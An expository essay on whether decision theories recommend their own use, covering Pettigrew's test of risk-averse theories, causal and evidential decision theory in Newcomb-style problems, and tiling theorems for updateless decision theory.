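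Maximin passes in other settings too. A rival could have a better worst case overall only by improving on Maximin in the problem where Maximin does worst, but there Maximin has already picked the option with the best worst case. Maximin permits choosing an option worth 0 or 0.5 over one worth 0 or 1 in the same states, because their worst cases tie, but Pettigrew shows that it still passes with an extra clause forbidding such choices.

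Hurwicz rules can fail to endorse themselves if the range of problems changes. Suppose that a rule gives equal weight to the best and worst cases, and that a person will either receive 10 or have to choose between a guaranteed 4 and a gamble worth 0 or 10. If the person faces the choice, the rule scores the gamble at 5 and the guarantee at 4, so it selects the gamble. If the rule instead evaluates plans in advance, the best case is 10 under either plan, but the worst case is 0 with the gamble and 4 with the guarantee. The plan to gamble scores 5 and the plan to take the guarantee scores 7, so the rule recommends against the choice it would later make.

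The abstract on the Oxford Faculty of Philosophy's *John Locke Lectures* page (2025) describes every theory except expected utility theory as suboptimal by its own standards, which goes further than these results. However, Pettigrew's handout for the same lecture lists Maximin and the Hurwicz rules as sometimes self-recommending.

The theory that permits every option also passes the test easily, whatever problems one expects. Pettigrew thinks it is more surprising that expected utility theory passes, because that theory is strict and usually permits only one option. Global Dominance is lenient, yet it sometimes fails. It forbids an option only if another option's lowest expected utility is higher than the first option's highest.

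Strictness removes one easy way of passing, but others remain. The rule of always picking the option with the lowest expected utility is just as strict as expected utility theory and passes by the same proof, with "at most as high" in place of "at least as high". Expected utility theory also passes when a person applies it with absurd credences, since the proof works for any credences. The proof depends on expected utilities adding up across problems, which they do whether one maximises or minimises them. Passing is therefore evidence against internal conflict in the theory, but only weak evidence that maximising expected utility is rational.

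### Whether a self-undermining theory can be correct

Pettigrew's argument that the correct theory could never forbid its own use assumes that following the correct theory is always permissible. Making an exception for theories that are too hard to follow doesn't help defend the theories in question because, as Pettigrew and colleagues point out, these theories forbid their own use even when following them takes no effort and involves no mistakes. Pettigrew and colleagues also set aside cases in which how a person chooses affects which problems they face.

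Without those complications, the conflict is between a plan and one of its parts. In the bet with an 0.8 chance of winning, the agent would like to set a price ceiling of 0.71, but if the price turns out to be 0.68, they would rather decline. Ulysses had himself tied to the mast because he expected the Sirens to distort his judgement. This agent expects to have the same values and the same credence in winning, and to know more about the price, so it is odd for them to want protection from their later choice.

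A defender of risk aversion could still deny that the two verdicts contradict each other, because one evaluates a ceiling against all the prices that might come up and the other evaluates a purchase at a known price. On this view, a series of permissible choices can add up to an impermissible plan. Pettigrew's premise excludes that possibility, but the defender already thinks the value of a gamble depends on what else might have happened, which is why they reject Independence. The argument should therefore move someone who is undecided about Independence more than someone who has already rejected it.

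### Money pumps and unusual problems

The older way to criticise these theories is to find a series of choices in which following them guarantees a loss. Suppose someone chooses between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it rains, and then between 1 for certain and a bet that pays 3 if it doesn't. If they follow maximin, they take the certain 1 both times and end up with 2, although the two bets together would have paid 3 whether or not it rained. A *money pump* is an argument of this kind in which the person pays for a series of swaps and ends up with what they started with, minus the payments.

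Pettigrew doesn't think such cases are decisive, because they leave out how the theory does in other situations, which his test takes into account. His test also involves only one decision, so it avoids the reply that no single self is at fault for a loss that results from decisions made at different times.

An example from his lecture shows that the two tests can disagree. A very risk-averse agent, with the risk function *p*³, can buy bets on an evenly matched tennis game that cost £1 each and pay £3 if they win. The agent declines every bet, so if they are offered one on each player, they miss a guaranteed profit of £1. But suppose the two bets are equally likely to be on the same player or on different players. By the agent's own measure, always declining is worth 0, while always accepting is worth about −0.69 because they could lose £2. Their other available plans are also worth less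 than 0. The agent's theory therefore endorses always declining, even though this makes them exploitable.

The same objection applies to some of Pettigrew's own cases. The Allais argument uses an 11% chance of facing one particular choice, with the alternative chosen to make the theory fail, and a defender can say that people seldom have such expectations. Pettigrew and colleagues answer that a single case might reveal an inconsistency even if nobody ever faces it, but they don't rely on this alone, so the calculations over many problems matter. They have no general result about how widespread the failures are, and none could cover all expectations, since these theories pass when the problem is known in advance.

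### Replies open to a defender of risk aversion

A defender of the theory could say that it doesn't apply to choices between theories. This restriction seems arbitrary, because a plan in the Allais case offers the same probabilities of the same sums as an ordinary lottery.

They could also change how people learn. If the agent's credences moved in the right way when they heard the price, their later choices would match their plan. But to buy at prices up to 0.71, the agent would need a credence of about 0.84 in winning, since 0.84² is about 0.71. The agent would have to raise their credence from 0.8 on hearing a price that has nothing to do with who wins. Pettigrew and colleagues call this option a significant bullet to bite.

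A better reply is to be *resolute*, which means using the theory once to choose a plan and then keeping to it. The agent sets a ceiling of 0.71 and buys at 0.68, though they would decline that purchase if they considered it alone. This removes the conflict without changing the risk function or how the agent updates, and the agent does as well as possible by their own measure.

The drawback is that their choices now depend on things that might have happened but didn't. With a 0.3 chance of winning and a uniformly distributed price, the resolute agent plans never to buy, so they refuse the bet even at a price of 0.05. They would have bought it if they had known from the start that the price would be 0.05. A defender also has to say how much a plan should cover, since a plan made for a single bet may differ from one made for a lifetime of decisions. The theory's rating of its own choices changes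 with the range of problems included.

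## Causal decision theory recommends replacing itself

The proof that expected utility theory permits its own use assumes that a person's choice has no bearing on the state of the world. Real choices often do, either because they cause something or because they are a sign of something already true. *Evidential decision theory* counts both. It values an act by the outcomes a person should expect on learning that they will perform it. *Causal decision theory* counts only what the act would cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that the theory lets the probabilities of outcomes depend on the option, but only if the dependence is causal and not merely evidential.

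*Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) illustrates the difference with an invented gene that makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew gum die of abscesses, against 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. For someone who doesn't know whether they have the gene, learning that they will chew gum is bad news, so evidential theory seems to tell them to abstain. Causal theory tells them to chew, because gum lowers the risk whether or not they have the gene. Some evidential theorists reply that the urge to chew is already the bad news, and that acting on it adds nothing. Cases like this have made many philosophers prefer causal theory, which *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes as the academic standard.

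### Newcomb's problem before and after the prediction

The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known case in which the two theories disagree, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. A transparent box contains $1,000. An opaque box contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. A person may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A predictor has already studied the person, and it put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted that they would take that box alone. Suppose the predictor is right about 99% of the people who take one box and 99% of the people who take both, and every dollar is worth the same to the person.

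Evidential theory treats the choice as evidence about the prediction:

value of one box = 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

value of both boxes = 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

It therefore recommends taking one box. An agent who uses causal theory (a causal agent) reasons that nothing they do now can change what is in the opaque box. If their credence that it contains the million is *q*, taking one box is worth $1,000,000 × *q* and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is, so they take both.

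Now suppose that the causal agent considers the problem a day before the predictor studies them, and that they can change how they will choose. A person might do this by making an unbreakable resolution, and a computer program by rewriting its own code. Making the change is an act that affects the prediction, so the expected values under causal theory are now the same as under evidential theory, $990,000 for becoming a one-boxer and $11,000 for remaining a two-boxer. The agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for the change. The predictor needn't be very accurate. If it is right with probability *a*, a one-boxer expects $1,000,000 × *a* and a two-boxer expects $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − *a*), so the change raises the expected payoff whenever *a* is above 50.05%.

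A causal agent who expects to meet such a predictor is therefore not reflectively stable. Yudkowsky allows one exception, an agent who values causal reasoning for its own sake so highly that it would not give it up for any sum of money. That agent is stable only because of this preference, and a similar preference for any other method would make that method stable too.

### The successor it would build

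Arbital's *Son of CDT* gives that name to the theory a causal agent would write to replace its own. The new theory contains an odd exception, and it is neither evidential decision theory nor a theory that always takes one box.

Suppose one predictor scans the agent on Monday, the agent rewrites itself on Tuesday, and a second predictor scans it on Wednesday. Both predictors fill their boxes on Thursday. On Tuesday the agent can still affect the Wednesday scan, so it writes a successor that takes only one box from the second predictor. It can't affect the Monday scan, and whatever that scan contains, a successor that takes both of the first predictor's boxes will collect $1,000 more than one that doesn't. The agent therefore writes a successor that takes both. But a good predictor can work out from the Monday scan that the agent will make this exception, and will usually leave its opaque box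 empty. The agent can expect about $990,000 from the second predictor and $11,000 from the first, although both filled their boxes on the same day.

According to Soares and Fallenstein, a causal agent that rewrites itself at a given moment would build a successor that forever chooses whatever would have been best according to the causal relations at that moment. They also show that the agent may turn down the improvement if the offer comes late. For example, someone might be about to copy an agent and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, the agent can rewrite itself to cooperate, and it does so because this will cause both to cooperate. After the copying, each treats the other's choice as independent of its own. If the other cooperates with probability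 *p*, cooperating is worth 2*p* and defecting is worth 2*p* + 1. Neither then has any reason to rewrite itself, even though their values haven't changed and they run identical programs.

Their Retro Blackmail problem shows most clearly how the exception hurts the agent. A researcher has a copy of an agent's original code and can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays $100 million. The researcher will release it only if confident that the agent would pay. After the code is copied but before the researcher decides, the agent gets a chance to rewrite itself. Rewriting itself to refuse all such demands would protect it, since the researcher could foresee the rewrite from the original code. But the causal agent reasons that its present choice can't influence the researcher's copy, and that if the virus comes anyway, paying will be $50 million cheaper than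 refusing. So the agent stays willing to pay, and the researcher, who can foresee this too, releases the virus. Depending on how one draws the causal relations, the agent might even pay up to $49 million to avoid the protective rewrite.

These critics object to the successor as well as to the instability. If causal theory had replaced itself with a good theory, its defects would matter less, at least to an engineer, since any agent able to rewrite itself would soon be rid of them. Instead it produces a theory that treats two predictors differently because of when the rewrite took place. The successor also seems to be stable. Its standard of evaluation stays fixed at the moment of the change, so later reflection gives it no reason to change again. But an agent that had rewritten itself on Sunday would take one box from both predictors and be just as stable as the agent that waited until Tuesday.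 The two successors recommend different choices with the Monday predictor, and each endorses itself, so stability can't be what makes either of them right.

A defender of causal decision theory can answer that the date isn't arbitrary, because it separates what the agent could still influence from what it couldn't. A rewrite on Tuesday could not have changed Monday's scan. That answer is consistent, but it relies on the same principle that recommends taking both boxes, so it won't persuade anyone who doubts that principle.

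### Death in Damascus

Causal theory is also unstable in a way that doesn't involve changing one's method. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper describe a man who has an appointment with Death. Death's appointment book names a city, chosen weeks ahead from a very reliable prediction of where the man will be. He can go to Damascus or Aleppo, and he dies if he goes to the city in the book. The more confident he becomes that he will go to Damascus, the more confident he should be that Death is waiting there, and the better Aleppo looks. If he then settles on Aleppo, Damascus looks better.

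An option is *ratifiable* if it still looks at least as good as every alternative once the person supposes that they have decided on it. As Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, recounts, Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea as a kind of equilibrium for individual decisions, similar to the equilibria of game theory. Neither city is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, by contrast, the causal agent has a ratifiable option:

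| The person supposes they have decided on | Causal value of one box | Causal value of both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Both boxes | $10,000 | $11,000 |

Taking both boxes looks better on either supposition, so a causal agent in front of the boxes can be settled on taking both. The day before, the same agent would still have paid up to $979,000 to become someone who takes only one. A theory can therefore recommend its own replacement even when the choices it recommends are ratifiable.

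One could require that a choice be ratifiable. *Decisions in Dynamic Settings* attributes to Harper the rule of discarding every unratifiable option and then taking the best of the rest, judged at the last moment for deliberation. In the Damascus case, this rule discards both cities, unless the man can also choose at random in a way that Death can't predict.

Skyrms, Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce have defended a different reply, in which deliberation takes time and the man's credences about his own choice change as he deliberates. Suppose survival is worth 100 to him, the journey to Aleppo is 10 worse than the journey to Damascus, and the prediction is 99% reliable. If he begins with a credence of 0.5 in going to Damascus, Damascus is worth 50 and Aleppo 40, so he leans towards Damascus. As his credence in going there rises, so does his credence that Death will be there, which lowers the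 value of Damascus. At a credence of about 0.55, both cities are worth 45. He then has no reason to lean further towards either, and the theory permits both.

Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, uses this idea to answer alleged counterexamples by Andy Egan. In one, a man can press a button that kills all psychopaths, and he thinks that only a psychopath would press it. Egan holds that causal theory wrongly tells the man to press, because he starts out confident that he isn't a psychopath. Joyce replies that Egan has made the man choose before processing all his information about what his act would cause. As the man leans towards pressing, he should become less confident that he would survive it. Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, appeals to the same sort of dependence between credences and choices to answer Adam Elga's dilemma for causal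 theory in a deterministic world.

The reply works well for a single choice, but it is less reassuring when the choice comes in many small steps. *Binding and Its Consequences* (Meacham 2010) discusses a version by Reed Richter in which the man starts in the desert halfway between the cities. Each is an hour away, and jackals will eat him if he is still outside at nightfall, in five hours. Each step towards Aleppo is evidence that he will end up there, so he turns round, and then each step towards Damascus has the same effect. He wanders about for four hours and then walks to whichever city is nearer. He can foresee all this, so he would pay to commit himself to either city at the start. The instability within the decision therefore also gives him a reason to change his method.

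### A case without a predictor

The philosopher Brian Skyrms described decision rules as self-recommending in 1982, long before Pettigrew's work on the subject. In a passage that Meacham quotes, Skyrms noted that a rule might recommend itself for some series of problems and a conflicting rule for others. Meacham adds that a rule's failure to recommend itself is not always a criticism of it. A person who expects to forget something, acquire different values or give in to temptation has good reason to want to follow a different rule later. So Meacham considers only agents who expect to learn in the standard way, keep their values and follow their theory without lapses.

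Causal theory still fails in an example from Meacham that involves no prediction. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but if she accepts infinitely many, she will be expelled from Eden, which is a loss of 10 units. Accepting any given piece makes her slightly better off whatever she does about the others, so causal theory recommends accepting every piece. She then gets the whole apple, worth 1, but loses 10, ending with −9. A rule of taking the first hundred pieces and then stopping would have given her almost 1.

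Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the case, blame it on Eve's inability to bind herself. If she could commit herself in advance to a finite number of pieces, causal theory would recommend it. Meacham objects that an Eve who can bind herself has extra options and so faces a different problem, and the theory's success there doesn't justify its advice in the original one. Eve's inability to bind herself would excuse the theory if no theory could do better without that power, but some can. A theory could, for example, require people to do whatever they would have bound themselves to do, which is close to the idea behind updateless decision theory.

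Someone might reasonably distrust intuitions about making infinitely many decisions in two minutes. An Eve who followed evidential decision theory would also eat the whole apple, so the case doesn't favour that theory. But it shows that causal decision theory can recommend replacing itself even when no one can read the agent's mind.

### "Why aren't you rich?"

In Newcomb's problem, one-boxers usually leave with a million dollars and two-boxers with a thousand, and both sides know in advance that this will happen. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they are the rational ones. Gibbard and Harper answered that if someone predicts behaviour well and pays people a lot for predicted irrationality, irrational people will get rich. Lewis gave much the same answer in "Why Ain'cha Rich?" (1981). On this view, the two-boxer almost always had a choice between nothing and $1,000 and took the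 $1,000, while the one-boxer had a choice between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and took the smaller sum.

Joyce turns the answer into a dialogue, which Yudkowsky quotes. Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one. Rachel admits that she would like to be the type of person Irene is, but says that she is wishing for Irene's options, not approving of her choice. Yudkowsky objects that Rachel is wishing to be a person who takes one box, and that she could have become one simply by taking one box. She isn't wishing for Irene's genes, upbringing or style of reasoning, which the predictor ignores. The predictor would have filled the box for anyone who was going to take it alone.

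Meacham finds the reply about rewarded irrationality unsatisfying as well. It gives two-boxers a consistent account of why they are poor, but an evidential theorist will say that if the predictor reliably rewards an act in advance, the act is rational. He thinks the better defence is to find cases in which other theories also leave people poor. Gibbard and Harper suggested one in which both boxes are transparent. Once people can see the contents, evidential theory also recommends taking both boxes, so evidential agents usually find the million missing. People who would take one box no matter what they saw usually get the million.

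Arntzenius found a case in which causal agents do better than evidential ones. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten baseball games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the person whether they will win it. Causal agents ignore the prediction, since it has no effect on the game, and bet on the Yankees every time, for an expected gain of $7. Evidential agents bet on the Red Sox every time, because they would rather win $2 than $1 if told they will win, and would rather lose $1 than $2 if told they will lose. Their expected loss is $7.

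Because of these cases, evidential theorists can't claim that their theory generally makes people richer. Greene (2018) similarly concludes in *Success-First Decision Theories* that the wealth of evidential agents in Newcomb's problem doesn't vindicate their theory, because their success doesn't generalise. But this weakens the case for only one rival to causal decision theory. It wouldn't affect a theory that recommended taking one box in Newcomb's problem and betting on the Yankees in the baseball series.

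Evidential theory can also fail to endorse itself. In a variant by Yudkowsky, experimenters give each subject one of two sodas at random. One creates an unconscious craving for chocolate ice cream and earns the subject $1,000,000, while the other creates a craving for vanilla and earns nothing. Eating vanilla earns an extra $1,000. Among past subjects who chose each flavour, 90% had drunk the matching soda. When the ice cream arrives, the evidential value of chocolate is $900,000 and that of vanilla is $101,000, so an evidential agent eats chocolate. But a commitment made before drinking the soda isn't evidence about which soda the agent will get. Committing to chocolate is worth $500,000 and committing to vanilla $501,000, so the agent would rather commit to vanilla.

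### Whether a theory can be right and advise against its own use

Many defenders of causal decision theory accept that it recommends its own replacement. Derek Parfit gave the classic argument for this attitude in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him wildly irrational for a few hours, so that threats no longer work on him. Taking the drug is rational, but what he does under its influence is still irrational. Parfit called a theory *self-effacing* if it tells people to make themselves believe some other theory, and he argued that a theory can be self-effacing without being false.

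This depends on the difference between a standard of right choice and a procedure for choosing. Someone who wants to fall asleep should avoid thinking about how to do it. The standard "do whatever will get you to sleep" is still correct for them, but thinking about it in bed violates it by keeping them awake. If causal theory is a standard, an act is rational when its expected effects are best. Becoming a one-boxer before the scan meets this standard, and so does taking both boxes after it. Someone who has become a one-boxer will later take only one box, which falls short of the standard by $1,000, but becoming a one-boxer gained them the million.

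The insomniac who stops consulting the standard falls asleep, which meets the standard, whereas the successful one-boxer makes a choice that is irrational by causal theory. The drugged man is a closer parallel, but the robber responds to the man's whole state of mind, and his irrational acts are a by-product. Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice. A person can't have the profitable disposition and also make the choice that is rational by causal theory, because the disposition is to make the other choice. The defender can reply that an act doesn't become rational just because it is inseparable from a profitable disposition. Neither side has much to add after that, and they still disagree about whether rationality applies primarily to acts or to policies.

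Spohn, in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, denies that a causal theorist has to choose. He had defended taking both boxes since 1976, but came to see the complaint about rewarded irrationality as self-pitying. His argument begins with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist with a machine that detects intentions will pay $10,000 to anyone who, at midnight, intends to drink a toxin the next day. The toxin causes a few hours of illness, and the payment doesn't depend on drinking it. If a person leaves the decision until the next day, they have no reason to drink, so it seems they can't form the intention either. Spohn says they should decide before midnight, because that decision causes both the machine's reading and the drinking, and the two effects together are well worth having.

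Spohn applies the same analysis to Newcomb's problem. If the decision causes both the prediction and the act, then deciding to take one box causes the million to be there, and causal theory recommends that decision without needing to replace itself. But the person may not have heard of the problem until after the predictor has finished. Spohn answers that they may have been committed to one box all along by being rational, just as people believe there are no polar bears in Africa before they consider the question. He concedes that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. It also requires the person not to reconsider when they reach the boxes. A causal agent who does reconsider will find that taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so the original conflict returns as a question about whether to keep a decision.

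### When the environment reacts to the theory

Pettigrew's argument that a correct theory would always endorse itself fails if the environment reacts to the theory an agent uses. Yudkowsky gives the example of a parent who must choose between box A, with $1,000, and box B, with $2,000. A superintelligence monitors the parent's thoughts and will kill their daughter unless the parent chooses alphabetically, without considering the consequences. Taking box A to save her doesn't count. A parent who can rewrite their own method should do so, and any theory on which the daughter's life matters more than $2,000 will recommend doing so. The correct theory would therefore rank another above itself in some case of this kind.

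So the argument holds at most where using a theory affects the world only through the choices it leads to. Yudkowsky suggests a roughly similar condition for a fair test, that the outcome may depend on the kind of choice the agent makes but on nothing else about the agent. He also argues that no method can outperform causal decision theory on a narrower class of problems, where the outcome depends only on acts the agent has already performed.

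| Problem | What the payoff depends on | Does a causal agent want a different method? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bet | The act, once performed | No |
| Newcomb's problem | The act, and a prediction of the act | Yes |
| Alphabetical boxes | The reasoning that led to the act | Yes, and so does any agent who cares about the consequences |

The dispute is about the middle row. For Yudkowsky, the prediction is just another way the choice affects the outcome, so Newcomb's problem is a fair test and Pettigrew's argument should apply. (He notes that in Nozick's original version the predictor leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to toss a coin, which makes that version unfair by Yudkowsky's own condition.) For a causal theorist, the prediction depends on a fact about the agent that, like a gene, was in place before the act and is not influenced by it.

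### A false theory, a useful commitment or an unfair test

A correct theory is certain to fail with the alphabetical boxes, so causal theory's failure there is no evidence against it. But a theory can avoid failure in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky describes an agent, Gloria, who works out how well each kind of chooser does and then chooses as the most successful kind would. She has no reason to want a different method on any problem that meets his condition. But if the boxes are transparent and she can see the million, she still leaves the $1,000 on the table, though only her own method prevents her from taking it. Causal theorists consider this a much worse defect than instability.

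Suppose someone with a 50% credence in causal decision theory thinks that a correct theory has a 50% chance of failing in Newcomb's problem and an incorrect one has an 80% chance (these numbers are invented). A failure then has a likelihood ratio of 0.625, which should lower their credence to about 38%. Someone who is sure that only effects matter would put a correct theory's chance of failing at 100%, so the failure can't count against the theory for them. The argument from self-replacement is therefore weakest against the people it is aimed at, as the argument from Independence was against committed defenders of risk aversion.

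The complaint that the test is unfair is right about the alphabetical boxes, is disputed in Newcomb's problem, and doesn't apply to Eve, since anyone who ate her apple would have lost as much. The advice to commit is less controversial, because causal and evidential theorists can agree, without settling which act is rational once the prediction is made, that someone who expects to face a good predictor and can still influence its prediction should become a one-boxer.

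The instability is better evidence about what a causal agent will do than about whether causal theory is true. If a causal agent can rewrite itself and expects to deal with predictors, its engineer should expect it to become a successor that is no longer a causal agent but still pays anyone who copied its code early enough.

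## Updateless decision theory proves that it would keep itself

When a causal agent rewrites itself, its successor's choices depend on the date of the rewrite. *Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, avoids this by having the agent judge every choice by its *prior*, the credences it had before it observed anything. The agent finds the way of responding to observations with the highest expected utility according to the prior, and it responds that way even if it now knows things that the prior left uncertain.

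An updateless agent can still use information. Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* describes updatelessness as deciding in advance whether to let an action depend on a piece of information. For example, the agent can plan to take an umbrella if it sees rain and leave it at home otherwise. It differs from an ordinary reasoner only when its plan for one situation affects what happens in another.

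### Paying after the coin has landed

The standard example comes from Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009). In the version with smaller sums that Demski, Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport use in *Understanding Trust* (March 2025), an honest and perfect predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $10. If it lands tails, Omega works out whether the agent would have paid on heads, and gives it $100 if so. Before the toss,

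value of the policy of paying = 0.5 × (−$10) + 0.5 × $100 = $45

and the policy of refusing is worth nothing.

Suppose the coin has landed heads and Omega asks for the $10. Nesov stipulates that nothing else in reality depends on the answer. Causal and evidential agents use their current credences, so they compare losing $10 with losing nothing, and they refuse. The updateless agent still uses its prior, which gives heads and tails equal probability, so it pays.

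Before the toss, causal and evidential agents would also value the policy of paying at $45, and would give up almost that much to bind themselves to it. So both theories undermine themselves here, even though an evidential agent takes one box in Newcomb's problem without a prior commitment. An updateless agent doesn't need to commit, because it will do what it would have committed to anyway.

### The proof for whole policies

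It seems to follow that an updateless agent would never want to change its method, but Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* still called this a conjecture in August 2024. Earlier work on the question mostly studied agents that reason by logical proof, and it ran into limits on what such agents can prove about themselves. *Understanding Trust* instead studies agents that maximise expected utility.

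In the paper's terms, an agent at one decision point trusts itself at a later one if it would not prefer to modify what it does there. A design *tiles* if the agent at earlier decision points trusts itself at later ones. A *policy* is a table listing one action for every possible observation, and a self-modifying action overwrites other entries in the table.

The first theorem concerns UDT 1.1, which compares all possible policies and adopts the one with the highest expected utility. Suppose one of these policies is to refuse to pay on heads, but also to rewire oneself before the toss so that one will pay. We can convert this into a policy without self-modification. First, we replace the rewiring with an action that looks the same from outside but changes nothing, such as a robot pretending to use a soldering iron. Then we write "pay" into the table as the response to heads. The result is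 called the *effective policy*, and an outside observer couldn't tell it from the original.

The theorem assumes Policy Fairness, which means that a policy's expected utility depends only on its effective policy. The policy with the rewiring and the one without it are therefore both worth $45. Every other self-modifying policy also has an equally good counterpart that modifies nothing, and the agent has considered that counterpart too. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

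The theorem guarantees that the agent ranks no modification above keeping its method, which is all that self-endorsement requires. Ties are possible, though, so the agent might still modify itself. For example, it is indifferent between rewiring itself to pay and simply paying.

Unlike the proof that expected utility theory permits itself, this one lets the state of the world depend on the agent's choice. A predictor can respond to the agent's policy in any way, as long as its response depends only on what the policy does.

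As in that earlier proof, though, the result hardly depends on the agent maximising expected utility. An agent that minimised expected utility would also pass if its ranking depended only on effective behaviour, and so would the resolute risk-averse agent. They pass because they choose a whole policy by one fixed standard and never reapply it from a later point of view.

Demski and colleagues are dissatisfied with the theorem for a different reason. A single calculation fixes the whole policy, so the agent never really has to trust a separate, later decision. A powerful agent also couldn't work out all its future responses in advance. They want a result that meets what they call the Vingean Principle, under which an agent must be able to trust a later decision without being able to predict it.

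### Choosing one action at a time

Dai's first version of the theory, UDT 1.0, looks more promising in this respect. An agent using it picks the best response to the observation it has just made, as judged by its prior, while remaining uncertain about how it responds to other observations. But the agent can fail to coordinate with itself.

In an example from the paper, someone asks an agent to press a red or a green button, erases its memory of the choice, tells it that this is the second time, and asks again. The agent gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if red both times, and otherwise nothing. If its credence that the other press is green is *q*, pressing green is worth $10 × *q* and pressing red is worth $5 × (1 − *q*), so it presses red if *q* is below a third. An agent whose prior makes it pessimistic about itself can therefore press red twice and collect $5. It would do better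 to turn itself into an agent that chooses whole policies.

The second theorem rules out such cases by assuming Policy Coordination, which requires that if some policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each action in that policy, considered on its own, also looks at least as good as the action the agent takes. The pessimistic button-presser violates this assumption because pressing green twice is the better policy, but switching only one press to green looks worse.

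Given both assumptions, the agent never strictly prefers a self-modifying action. Suppose it did at some point. By Policy Fairness, its effective policy is just as good as its actual one. By Policy Coordination, the effective policy's action at that point must then look at least as good as the self-modifying action. Since the effective policy contains no self-modifying actions, this contradicts the strict preference.

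Demski and colleagues acknowledge that the agent trusts itself because of a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that it believes its own decisions are good. The theorem doesn't explain why an agent should believe that.

### Getting trust from knowledge of the method

The paper's third theorem tries to do better by having the agent reason about its own decision rule. It covers only modifications that change a single other entry in the table and can't trigger further modifications. It also uses a finer version of fairness, on which forcing a later action is worth exactly as much as making the corresponding harmless gesture and learning that one will take the later action anyway. The remaining assumptions are about the agent's beliefs:

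- It is certain that it follows UDT 1.0, though it may not know which actions the rule will select (Knowledge of Decision Procedure).
- It is certain that the later action that looks best when considered alone is also part of the best pair of actions (Action Coordination).
- It values "I will take whichever later action belongs to the best pair" at least as highly as it values the best pair when the actions are spelled out (Faith in Joint Argmax).

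The next step is to compare forcing a later action with leaving it to the rule. Forcing it can't be worth more than the best pair of actions. By the first belief, the agent is sure to follow the rule, and by the second, the rule would select the later action that completes that pair. By the third, the agent can expect the pair's full value without knowing which later action that is. It therefore gains nothing by forcing the later action.

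This is an improvement because the agent now bases its trust on how it makes decisions. But Faith in Joint Argmax is a demanding assumption. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know the move. Action Coordination again excludes the button problem, so the third theorem still assumes that the agent's own actions won't work against it.

Later work relaxes some of these conditions. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (January 2026), a follow-up paper, *Communication & Trust*, no longer treats self-modifications as a separate class of actions with certain effects, and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. Demski considers this an incremental improvement.

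*Tiling Without Omniscience*, an unsigned manuscript that was online by June 2026, replaces Faith in Joint Argmax with a margin of error. If the agent undervalues its unknown later choice by at most ε, a self-modification can look better than the best alternative by at most ε. The manuscript argues that the average of this error over time falls to zero for an agent that keeps learning from its rewards. The argument still assumes fairness and limited modifications, and it needs either further conditions on how the agent's choices relate to each other or a requirement that the agent explore. Early errors can also be large even if the average falls to zero, and an agent that has made a permanent modification may not get the chance to correct it.

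### What the fairness assumption excludes

All these results depend on some form of fairness, which Demski and colleagues adapt from Yudkowsky's condition for a fair test. A problem may penalise an agent for walking east, for example, but not for being written in C++ instead of Python. This condition excludes the alphabetical boxes.

They defend the assumption by arguing that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Without one, the environment could punish any agent that keeps its design, and no theory could then be stable. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016) relies on a similar condition for a different class of agents, whose utilities and beliefs about what they will observe must not depend on their self-modifications.

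The defence seems right about deliberate punishment. The assumption doesn't make the test empty, since Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging both satisfy it and causal theory fails in both. But fairness can also fail without punishment. In the discussion below *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a commenter argues that an agent's decision now may be correlated with different facts from its decision later. Suppose a person can either program an AI to take a certain action or let it decide for itself a thousand years later, with a computer the size of Jupiter. The person's choice probably resembles the choices of other humans, while the AI's would resemble those of other superintelligences. An agent that cares about such correlations could have a reason to fix the action now, even if the action would be the same either way.

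The reply in that discussion was that tiling results always depend on assumptions, so one should ask under what conditions a theory tiles, not whether it does. Assuming that the two decisions are equivalent would deal with the counterexample, but both sides agreed that this is a big assumption. It may well be false for an agent that expects to become far more capable.

Dai developed the theory in response to Yudkowsky's work on decision theories that stay consistent over time and on reflection. It may therefore pass the test because it was designed with the test in mind, which is another reason to discount the result.

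### Good priors and bad ones

The theorems use expected utility calculated from the agent's own prior, and they hold even if that prior is bad. Suppose an updateless agent's prior gives a fair coin a 95% chance of landing heads. It values the policy of paying Omega at 0.05 × $100 − 0.95 × $10 = −$4.50, so it refuses. An agent with a prior of 50% pays. The decision changes at a credence in heads of 10/11, and agents above and below that threshold are equally stable. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* points out that the 0.5 in the usual calculation comes from Omega's statement that the coin is fair, so an agent needs some view about what it believed before it heard this.

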